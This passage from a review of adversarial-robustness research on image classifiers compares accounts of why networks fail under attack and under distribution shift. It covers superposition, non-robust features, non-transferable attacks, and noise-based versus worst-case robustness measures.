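Changing the program had almost no effect, whereas a barely visible perturbation made the network wrong about nearly everything. An attack on the code changes the numbers from which the program draws the curve, so it always produces a curve the program could have drawn. The researchers recomputed the correct label after every such attack. Larger changes to the code were less effective, partly because they often produced easier curves. Changes to the code and to the pixels have no common unit, so their sizes can't be compared directly, but attacks on the code did far less damage than attacks on the pixels at every size tested.

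Kindermans and Staats also measured how hard each curve was by estimating the smallest change to its code that would flip the correct label. About 6% of all test curves lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the curves that the network got wrong without an attack. Pixel attacks caused errors on easy and hard curves alike, and nearly all of these errors were on pictures the program could not have drawn.

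Noise training repaired most of the damage, but the noise account also predicts this, so the result does not favour either explanation. Typical noisy copies lay 4.8 from the clean picture, 32 times the attack budget, so the training covered the region that the attacker used. Noise training was less effective in higher dimensions. Accuracy under attack was 88.52% with four times as many pixels and the same change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats expect that a larger, cleaner ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

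Supporters of the worst-case-shift account can point out that a picture no program could draw comes from a different distribution, and that noise training worked by adding such pictures to the training data. Kindermans and Staats themselves say that adversarial examples clearly come from a different distribution. But "distribution shift" then covers anything missing from the training data, and the network's good performance on the other program's curves did not predict its performance on altered pixels.

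Supporters of the feature account can argue that the attack reversed non-robust features that predict whether a curve crosses itself. Kindermans and Staats do not rule this out. But such features would have to predict the label equally well for both programs, so they would cause failure under attack but not under shift, and the two failures would still have separate causes.

The experiment is limited because the network had no shortcut to learn and the shift was mild. Kindermans and Staats suggest adding a shortcut by drawing crossing and non-crossing curves from different distributions. A network trained on that dataset could have both failures, and an experimenter could then check whether the same features cause both.

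### Superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside networks, look for the fault in how a network stores the properties it detects. Each layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, its activations. Many of these researchers think that each property, or feature, such as "has wheels", corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer with n activations has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, however, the network can store many more than n features by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that activating one feature slightly activates every feature that it overlaps.

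Interference between features is usually small, but an adversary can make it add up. Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other feature directions. An adversary who activates each of those features by 0.05 adds only 0.005 per feature to the reading for "cat", but 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 in total, which is half of what a real cat would produce if it activated the direction with strength 1. Natural pictures rarely activate features in such a coordinated way.

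Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network uses more superposition when more of the numbers are zero, so Gorton and Lewis could control it by changing the data. They trained 30 networks with different shares of zeros and attacked each with perturbations of 10% of the average input size. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features had paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. The robust network they examined in detail had about half the average interference of its ordinary counterpart.

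An intervention like this is better evidence than the correlation across 18 networks. Changing the share of zeros also changes the inputs that the attack starts from, which confounds the result, though Gorton and Lewis think this should make them underestimate the effect.

Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis instead took ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points to untested confounds in their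 measure of superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification. Their artificial network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few dimensions and then picks the class with the most evidence. For this network they could derive the best perturbation for turning class j into class k:

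δ ∝ Wᵀ (w_k − w_j)

Here W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions the network uses to identify the two classes. The perturbations PGD found pointed almost exactly in this direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example. The table shows accuracy under attack (in percent) as the researchers added more classes.

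| Size of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Superposition alone made these networks vulnerable, without shifted data or spurious features. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

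Stevinson and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues, who trace fragility to patterns in the data. They argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile, depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that decide the label. They also give a different reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is that the networks arrange their feature directions in the same way. When strong correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with 5% when the data was uncorrelated.

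The evidence from more realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the last step of vision transformers, a current type of image classifier, and compared the interference between classes with the way attacks pushed each class's score. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This correlation shows which way the attacks push, but not whether interference is why they succeed. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that as the layer narrowed, corruption robustness in these networks rose and fell with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat. This is some evidence for separate causes, since narrowing the layer changed corruption robustness but had little effect on adversarial robustness. It also counts against superposition as the main cause of adversarial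 vulnerability in these networks, because those with little interference were about as easy to attack as those with a lot.

Supporters of the feature account can argue that non-robust features cause superposition, because a network that learns them has more to store. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment with 100 numbers and 20 hidden units, but made 30 features strong to represent robust ones and 70 weak to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. The network dropped none under ordinary training at the two highest levels.

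The result fits the feature account, but the experiment's design makes it unsurprising. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so with a squared-error loss, learning a weak feature reduced the loss only about 1/900 as much. Elimadi worked only with toy models and calls the match between their features and the robust and non-robust features of real images an approximation. The weak features also kept the same meaning throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would fail in a new environment.

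Interference could in principle cause failures under shift too. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less, which leaves more overlap among features that rarely do. A new environment might bring such features together, as when a landbird appears on a beach. None of these researchers tested this idea, and it would not explain the best-known failures, because a network with room for every feature would still learn that water predicts waterbirds.

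### Detecting attacks

If the two failures have separate causes, attacked pictures might look different inside a network from pictures from a shifted distribution. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that compares a batch of incoming pictures with a reference set of clean ones. The test measures how widely the network's internal representations of the batch spread out and how they respond to added Gaussian noise. It detected attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 almost every time, even with batches of ten pictures, while keeping the false alarm rate at a chosen level.

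Most standard attacks, such as PGD, are designed to fool only the classifier, so a detector that catches them may miss an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind. Zhou and colleagues report that their test also withstood an adaptive attack.

This is good evidence that attacked pictures differ from clean ones, but the test checks only whether two batches come from the same distribution. Zhou and colleagues warn that the test may also flag harmless shifts that change the same properties. A detector would support separate causes only if it could distinguish attacked batches from naturally shifted ones.

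Even a perfect detector of that kind would not rule out a shared cause. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an attack leaves the average of the features near +0.04 or −0.04, while an environment that breaks their link to the label leaves it near zero. A detector could easily tell the two batches apart, but the classifier fails on both because it relies on the weak features.

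## Whether attacks exploit the features that fail under shift

The feature account makes two claims about adversarial attacks. The first is that an attack works by reversing real patterns in the data, which any network could learn. If an attack instead exploits an accident of one trained network, there is little reason to expect a new hospital or camera to trigger the same fault. The second claim is that the patterns an attack reverses are the ones that stop predicting the label in a new environment. Researchers have tested the first claim in several ways but have hardly tested the second.

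### Attacks that teach another network nothing

Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence for the first claim was that a network trained on mislabeled, attacked pictures learned to classify real ones. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that do not produce this result.

Ordinary PGD changes a picture in whatever direction most favours the wrong class. If blue backgrounds go with airplanes, turning a dog into an "airplane" will probably make the picture slightly bluer, and the blue is a real pattern. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without any such content. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, f, and ten more from different random starting parameters. His attack then minimised

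L(f, x′, target class) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x′, correct class)

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label. The second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct, so it penalises any change that would push all of them towards "airplane". The search therefore has to find a change that alters only f's prediction.

He tested the result on a new ResNet-18 that was not used in the search. He also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' harder experiment, which uses the next class in the list as the label. All figures are percentages.

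| Attack | Target network gives the wrong label chosen | Fresh network gives the same wrong label | Accuracy on real pictures after training on the attacked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The new network scored 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned the visible content with the wrong names attached. It gave 75.9% of the test pictures the label that follows the correct one in the list.

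Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Its images are CIFAR-10-sized and either all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% are mislabeled. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fit them almost perfectly. Adversarial changes of 0.01 then altered its prediction on nearly every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so memorizing the mislabeled images seems to have caused the vulnerability.

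Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They had claimed that fixing a network's bugs would not be enough, because an attacker could still reverse the useful features. They also counted Nakkiran's experiment partly in their favour. His perturbations do not transfer to other networks, and networks trained on them do not learn to classify normal images. This fits the link between transfer and learning that they had already found across network designs.

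That reply seems fair, but it changes the question to what share of adversarial examples use features. If some do and others don't, the feature account can explain only those that do.

### How often ordinary attacks use bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates that share. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting parameters and averaged the copies' outputs. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation moved this average:

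JSΔ = (distance between the average outputs for x and x′) / (typical distance for real pictures of the two classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means that the perturbation from "dog" to "cat" changes the copies' outputs as much as replacing a real dog with a real cat would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation had little effect on any network except the one attacked, which makes it an adversarial bug.

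The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that have a score below 0.10, with the network's accuracy under attack in brackets. A dash means that the researchers give no percentage for that budget. Sharpness-aware training, in the middle column, looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters shift slightly, and it does not perturb the images.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
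|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 (66.5) | 27.8 (79.1) | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 (3.7) | 16.2 (7.5) | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 (0.7) | 3.8 (0.7) | 42.8 (78.8) |
| 8/255 | 0.2 (0.7) | 0.2 (0.6) | 36.6 (61.6) |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 (14.2) |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 (1.4) |

Most of the weakest attacks on the ordinary network used bugs, but the share depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, it is 23.1% at 1/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every attack also moved the other copies, as Ilyas and colleagues would predict.

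The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but did not make the shared features harder to reverse. The average ℓ∞ change needed to reverse them was 0.013 (about 3/255) for both the ordinary and the sharpness-aware network, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for the adversarially trained one.

Small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes also undo bugs much more often than they undo ordinary attacks. After these changes, pictures with ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Pictures with bugs made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

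Bugs still matter at 8/255, despite the 0.2%. PGD follows the gradient, which favours the shared features when the budget is large enough. At 8/255, Nakkiran's attack succeeded on nearly every picture with perturbations that did not transfer to a second network. He attacked a ResNet-18, but the 2026 researchers also got his method to work on their ResNet-50. A network that had lost all its non-robust features might therefore still be easy to attack. Conversely, the sharpness-aware network had fewer bugs but still kept only 0.6% accuracy at 8/255.

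The measure has its own weakness, because models with the same design, trained on the same pictures, could share a fault that comes from the design and not from the data. Stevinson and colleagues' superposition account explains transfer in roughly this way. The study using the measure partly addresses this problem by showing that low scores go with perturbations that teach a model nothing about real pictures. Training on Nakkiran-style pictures gave 7.8% accuracy on real ones, compared with 33.4% for pictures made with ordinary attacks. The study also cautions that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

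### What the exploited patterns are made of

A faint pattern that predicts "cat" could be a real detail of cats, such as the texture of their whiskers, or an artefact of the dataset that may not appear with cats in other data.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are of the whisker kind, which they call entangled with robust features. To test this, they trained a network on attacked pictures with random labels, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from an adversarially trained network so that only robust features should be useful. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the network should have done no better than guessing.

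It scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, depending on how robust the rebuilding network was. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it scored between 24.3% and 31.4%, where guessing gives about 11%.

Some of this could come from robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that they could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in Ilyas and colleagues' random-label experiment. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a fixed wrong label for each class, so that relying on robust features would lower the network's score. The scores fell to between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 21.8% and 24.4% on the ImageNet classes. The ImageNet result is fairly convincing. The CIFAR-10 scores are barely above chance, although Springer and colleagues point out that they should have been below chance without entanglement.

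Another possible explanation is that the rebuilt pictures are not purely robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that a network trained on such pictures had 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one, and that most of the successful attacks on it used shared features. The paper argues that this supports Springer and colleagues, since a robust feature may simply consist of many non-robust ones. If so, no procedure could keep one kind and discard the other, so a cleaner version of the test would be hard to design.

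If Springer and colleagues are right, attacks exploit real patterns, as the feature account says, but many of those patterns belong to the object and stay linked to the label in new settings. This would count against a common cause. However, their test pictures came from the same source as their training pictures, so they did not check whether the link holds elsewhere.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, took almost the opposite view of non-robust features. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns, and they compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that use no labels:

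- contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture as a pair;
- masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches;
- diffusion, which trains it to remove added noise.

They trained networks by each method on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. They scored each type of feature by dividing the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training, 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

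Attacks on the contrastive objective didn't transfer well to classification either. Perturbations within 4/255 that disrupted the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, whereas attacks on the classification objective lowered it to 0.78%. The gap depends partly on the design of the contrastive attack, since a simplified version lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

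Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only to the kind of training that produced them. This does not show that the features are accidents of a single network, because the attacks still transferred well between different network designs with supervised training. The low scores may also arise because the visible content of the non-robust pictures has nothing to do with the label, so a model trained without labels would tend to learn that content and miss a faint pattern. The result does not show that non-robust features are shortcuts in Geirhos and colleagues' sense either, because Li and colleagues changed the training method but not the source of the pictures.

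### Whether the same features fail on new data

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. It proposes that networks prefer the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore more complex ones, and that this preference leads to both adversarial vulnerability and failures under distribution shift. For instance, a network that must separate swans from bears might rely only on colour and then misclassify polar bears.

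Testing the idea required data in which every feature was known. In one dataset, each picture has a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph underneath. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. A GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy using the photographs alone. But networks of four designs, trained on the whole pictures, used only the digits. Swapping the digits at random, which broke their link to the label, left the networks' outputs unrelated to the correct class, while swapping the photographs had no effect.

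They then computed a single perturbation meant to fool one of the networks on every picture. The digit half of the pictures received 99.3% of the perturbation's ℓ2 budget. In two datasets made of plain numbers, the simplest feature received 99.6% and 99.9%.

In these networks, the attack exploited the same feature that failed under shift, as the feature account predicts. But the experiment's design nearly guaranteed this result, because an attack can't work through the photograph if the network ignores it, and the researchers chose which feature to break. They only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple.

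An experiment on a different artificial dataset had the opposite result. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red for five of the classes and slightly green for the other five, and reversed the tints in a minority of pictures. They varied how reliably this spurious feature predicted the label, then attacked the networks on test pictures that kept the tint. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate without an attack, and under attack their advantage grew to as much as four times its original size. The tint made the networks harder to fool, presumably because the attacker had to overcome the evidence it added. Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived, but it is no more contrived than the stacked digits and cars.

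So experiments on artificial data can come out either way, depending on how easily an attacker can reverse the unstable feature. Only tests on natural photographs can show which result is typical. Nobody seems to have run one, although the literature is large and may contain one.

### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment needs labeled pictures from several sources, such as hospitals, with one source held back. An ordinary network trained on the others supplies the features, which can be the activations in its second-to-last layer. Ilyas and colleagues' definitions then give three numbers for each feature: its usefulness on new pictures from the training sources, its usefulness on the held-back source, and its worst-case usefulness under attack. Features that are useful on the training sources but useless on the held-back source are unstable. If the feature account is right,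 these features should also be the least useful under attack.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) offers a method for separating the attributes that are always part of an object from those that merely appear with it, such as flowers or a vase. That would help with backgrounds, but people cannot label patterns they cannot see, so sorting these features requires the held-back source.

A correlation between the two measurements would not establish the cause, so the next step is to remove the unstable features and measure adversarial robustness again. Deleting them from the finished network is not enough, because retraining could rebuild them from earlier layers. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method called OrthoP that might help. It trains networks in sequence, removing from each one's input the directions that earlier networks relied on. The combined networks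 were more robust to Gaussian noise. The experiment also needs a control that removes equally useful but stable features, since removing any feature may change robustness.

Accuracy at 8/255 would be a poor measure of the result because it is close to zero for ordinary networks and can stay there even after a real weakness has shrunk, as it did for the sharpness-aware network. The average distance to the nearest error would be more sensitive, especially if reported separately for bugs and for feature-based attacks.

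Even then, a null result would need careful interpretation, as the earlier example with 10,000 weak features shows. Suppose half of them lose their link to the label in a new environment. Removing that half raises accuracy there from 97.7% to about 99.8%, which fixes most of the failure under shift. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.08 still reduces accuracy to about 0.2%, because the 5,000 stable features are just as easy to reverse. Removing the unstable features therefore hardly changes robustness, even though half of the original attack's effect went through them.

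The removal test would therefore also need a measurement, like Shah and colleagues', of how much of an attack's effect passes through the unstable features. If that share is large and removal moves the errors much further away than it does in the control, the two failures largely share a cause. If the share is large but removal does nothing, attackers use the unstable features but don't need them. If the share is small, the feature account is wrong about distribution shift, even if Ilyas and colleagues are right about attacks.

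## How far error in random noise predicts worst-case error

The half-space formula converts an error rate in noise into the distance to the nearest error, but only if the decision boundary is flat. Several groups have defined measures between random noise and worst-case search, and their results help show how much we can learn about real networks from a noise test.

### An adversary with a few random directions

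Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use a simple task to show how much error in random noise can differ from worst-case error. Each picture contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The pictures with vertical lines are brighter by a tiny amount at every pixel. A linear classifier can't detect the direction of the line, but it can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixel values.

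Suppose a linear classifier labels pictures of 100 by 100 pixels by their average brightness, and each picture's average is 0.01 above the threshold at which the label changes. An adversary can reach the threshold by darkening every pixel by 0.01, a change with an ℓ2 length of 1. A random change usually needs a length of about 100. For linear classifiers, the ratio between these two lengths grows as √d, where d is the number of input values.

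Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, filled in the range between the extremes with semi-random noise. They pick m random directions, and the adversary may combine these in any way but may not use any others. With m = 1, the adversary can only move along one random line. With m = d, it is the usual adversary. If r is the distance to the nearest error overall, the distance to the nearest error that this restricted adversary can reach is roughly

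r · √(d/m)

For a linear model, the shortest path to the boundary runs in a single direction. The projection of a unit vector in that direction onto a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space has a squared length of m/d on average, and so a length of about √(m/d). The best step inside the subspace therefore makes only about √(m/d) as much progress towards the boundary, and an adversary confined to the subspace has to go about √(d/m) times as far.

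The table applies the rule to a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) whose nearest error is 0.23 away. The last column gives the range that the theorem guarantees with at least 90% probability for a two-class linear model.

| Random directions available (m) | Distance from the rule | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 3.9 to 420 |
| 48 | 1.84 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The first row is consistent with the half-space formula, which gave a distance of 0.23 for a 1% error rate in noise of length about 5.5. If a flat boundary is 0.23 from the picture, about 1% of random directions reach it within 5.5. The range for m = 1 is very wide because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary. No two CIFAR-10 pictures are more than about 55 apart, so many of these lines leave the space of valid pictures before they reach an error.

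The middle row is more worrying for a defender. An adversary with 48 random directions controls only one dimension in 64, yet it needs a change of length 1.84, about the same as a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. Fawzi and colleagues point out that searching 1% of the dimensions finds errors only ten times further away than searching all of them.

A nonlinear boundary has to be nearly flat for the rule to hold. To measure flatness, the researchers fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary, on both sides, and take the smallest radius R that they get anywhere. The rule holds, up to a moderate constant factor, if

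r/R ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ is a number that approaches 1 as m grows. The reason is that a sphere of radius R curves away from a flat plane by about t²/(2R) over a sideways distance t. An adversary with few directions moves a long way sideways for every bit of progress towards the boundary, so even a slight bend can make a large difference.

In the example with 48 directions, ζ is about 1.9 and R must be at least 143, more than twice the greatest distance between any two CIFAR-10 pictures. With a single random direction, R must be nearly 4 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more curved boundary may still follow the rule. But the theorem is of little use for purely random noise unless the boundary is almost flat.

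The condition covers the boundary between the predicted class and each nearby class, but not corners where three classes meet, which can be sharp even in a linear model. Fawzi and colleagues could not easily measure R in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of three networks. Away from the corners, the boundaries looked almost straight. For one network, the curvature estimated from the slices satisfied the condition for subspaces with as few as a thousandth of the dimensions. A slice can miss the directions in which a boundary curves most, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

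Their direct test of the rule is stronger evidence. On four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they measured the distance to the nearest error in random subspaces, using 1,000 images for each network, and divided it by the distance predicted from the rule. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and every subspace, down to 1% of the dimensions. The ratio varied more between images in the smaller subspaces, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 on MNIST.

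The test didn't cover the case of a single random direction, so it supports the rule only for an adversary who does a little searching. The rule also seems to hold when the directions aren't quite random. In one demonstration, the adversary could only add copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions, sizes and strengths. A faint mixture of these words changed a network's label to "pineapple".

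### A sliding scale of averages

Semi-random noise limits where the adversary may search. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, let the perturbation be anywhere in the budget and vary how much the worst ones count. For a picture x with label y, they compute

( average over δ of L(x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q)

where L is the loss and δ is a random perturbation within the budget. With q = 1, this is the average loss in noise. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst one counts.

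Suppose a network has a loss of 10 on a fraction p of the perturbations and almost none on the rest. The measure is then about 10 · p^(1/q). If p is 1 in 10,000, the measure is 0.001 at q = 1, about 4 at q = 10 and 9.1 at q = 100. If p is 1 in 10^100, the measure is only 1 even at q = 100. So q determines how rare a failure can be and still noticeably affect the measure.

Drawing perturbations at random gives a poor estimate for large q, because the average depends on losses that the sample almost never contains. Rice and colleagues instead draw perturbations with probability proportional to L^t, raising t in equal steps from 0 to q. The first draws are plain noise, and later ones concentrate increasingly where the loss is high. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses at all the draws. They sample using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the loss but adds random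 momentum, so at large t it behaves much like an attack.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gave an estimate of 1.2, while the new method gave 5.0. The next table shows the new method's estimates for three networks, with perturbations of up to 0.03 in ℓ∞, slightly less than 8/255. The last column shows the average loss under a PGD attack.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
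|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest average loss in noise of the three. It does better than the ordinary network by q = 10 and better than the noise-trained one by q = 100, and it does far better than both under attack. Someone worried about attacks who compared only average loss in noise would therefore choose the wrong network.

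The noise-trained network beats the ordinary one in every column, so the noise test ranks those two correctly, but it gives a very poor estimate of the size of the benefit. A loss of 14 means the network gives the correct label a probability of less than one in a million.

The two extremes were much closer together for small rotations, crops, flips and changes of scale than for pixel changes. For an ordinary network, the estimate at q = 1,000 was 4.9, and the worst loss found was 5.6. That makes sense if the gap between random and worst-case changes grows with the number of dimensions, since these transformations have only a few parameters. But the worst loss came from the same kind of sampling, so a better search might have found a larger one.

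They also trained networks on this measure. On MNIST, the best network had a loss of 1.6 under attack, compared with 7.4 for a network trained on random perturbations and 0.27 for one trained on PGD attacks. Training on CIFAR-10 was difficult because it needs so many samples per image.

### Allowing a fixed share of failures

A simpler compromise is to require a network to be right on most perturbations. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets a tolerance ρ and counts a picture as a success if the network correctly labels at least a share 1 − ρ of its perturbed copies. The share of pictures that succeed is the network's probabilistic robustness. Adversarial robustness requires every perturbed copy to be labeled correctly. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) similarly treats average-case robustness as the probability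 that the label stays the same in noise, and adversarial robustness as only whether that probability falls below one.

Robey and colleagues proved that even a tiny tolerance ρ makes the problem much easier when the data come from two Gaussian distributions and the perturbations are spread evenly over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier's extra error shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the dimension, for any fixed ρ above zero, but it doesn't shrink for ρ = 0.

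In 3,072 dimensions, only 1% of the perturbations in a ball of radius ε move a picture more than about 4% of ε towards a linear classifier's decision boundary. Only one in a million moves it more than 9% of ε, and only one in a billion more than 11%. The classifier may therefore be right on all but a billionth of these perturbations and still fail against an attacker who moves the picture by little more than a tenth of ε.

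The researchers present this as an advantage, because adversarial training gives up accuracy to guard against very rare perturbations. That is reasonable if nobody is searching for those perturbations, but an attacker is, so we can infer very little about attacks within the same budget from probabilistic robustness at any practical tolerance.

Their training method samples perturbations and minimizes the average of the worst few losses, a quantity called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the resulting network was right on at least 99% of sampled perturbations for 88.55% of test images, compared with 79.17% for an ordinary network and 82.32% for one trained on PGD attacks. Under a PGD attack, however, its accuracy was only 0.71%, compared with 1.25% for the ordinary network and 47.07% for the PGD-trained one.

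### Estimating very rare failures

If the important failures are so rare, one could try to measure their probability directly. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) measure robustness as the probability that some wrong class beats the right one on a random perturbed input. They argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so knowing this probability is more useful than knowing whether any failure exists.

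If the failure rate were one in a billion, plain sampling would need about a billion runs to find a single failure. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. The method starts with ordinary random samples and sets a threshold that, for example, the worst-scoring 10% exceed. It copies those samples until there are as many as before, then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that would take it below the threshold. It then sets a new threshold for the worst 10% of the resulting samples and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero, the score at which the network fails.

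Each round multiplies the probability by 0.1, so if nine rounds are needed, the failure probability is 0.1 to the power of nine, or one in a billion. With 1,000 samples per round and 100 moves per sample, this takes about 900,000 runs of the network instead of billions. The method also produces a set of failing inputs.

If no failure exists, the thresholds would keep approaching zero indefinitely, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report the probability as zero. A failing input proves that the network can fail, but a reported zero is only statistical evidence that it doesn't. Formal verification can prove that a network never fails within a given region, but it doesn't scale to large networks. Webb and colleagues report that their method reproduced formal verification's results on benchmark problems and also worked on larger networks.

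For attacks on images, the probability that random noise causes an error can be far below one in a billion. In the earlier example of a linear model whose nearest error is 0.23 away, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 always succeeds. Random perturbations spread evenly over the ball of radius 0.5 hit an error only about once in 10^160 draws, so no plain noise test within this ball would detect the problem.

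Splitting could in principle reach such an error in about 160 rounds, but each round keeps the most damaging perturbations and refines them, which is a kind of search. The measure of Rice and colleagues also becomes a kind of search at large q. Both methods can approach the worst case because they favour harmful perturbations instead of sampling at random.

### Noise scores and attack scores across many networks

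Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared probabilistic and adversarial robustness in 229 networks spanning ten designs, seven datasets and 13 training methods. They found that adversarial training improves both, whereas training on random perturbations improves only probabilistic robustness.

The table below gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The noise changes each value by a random amount of up to 0.03. The third column of figures is the second multiplied by the accuracy on clean pictures, which roughly converts it to a share of all test pictures.

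| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on over 99% of noisy copies, among correctly labeled pictures | Same, among all pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Random perturbations | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 0.0 |
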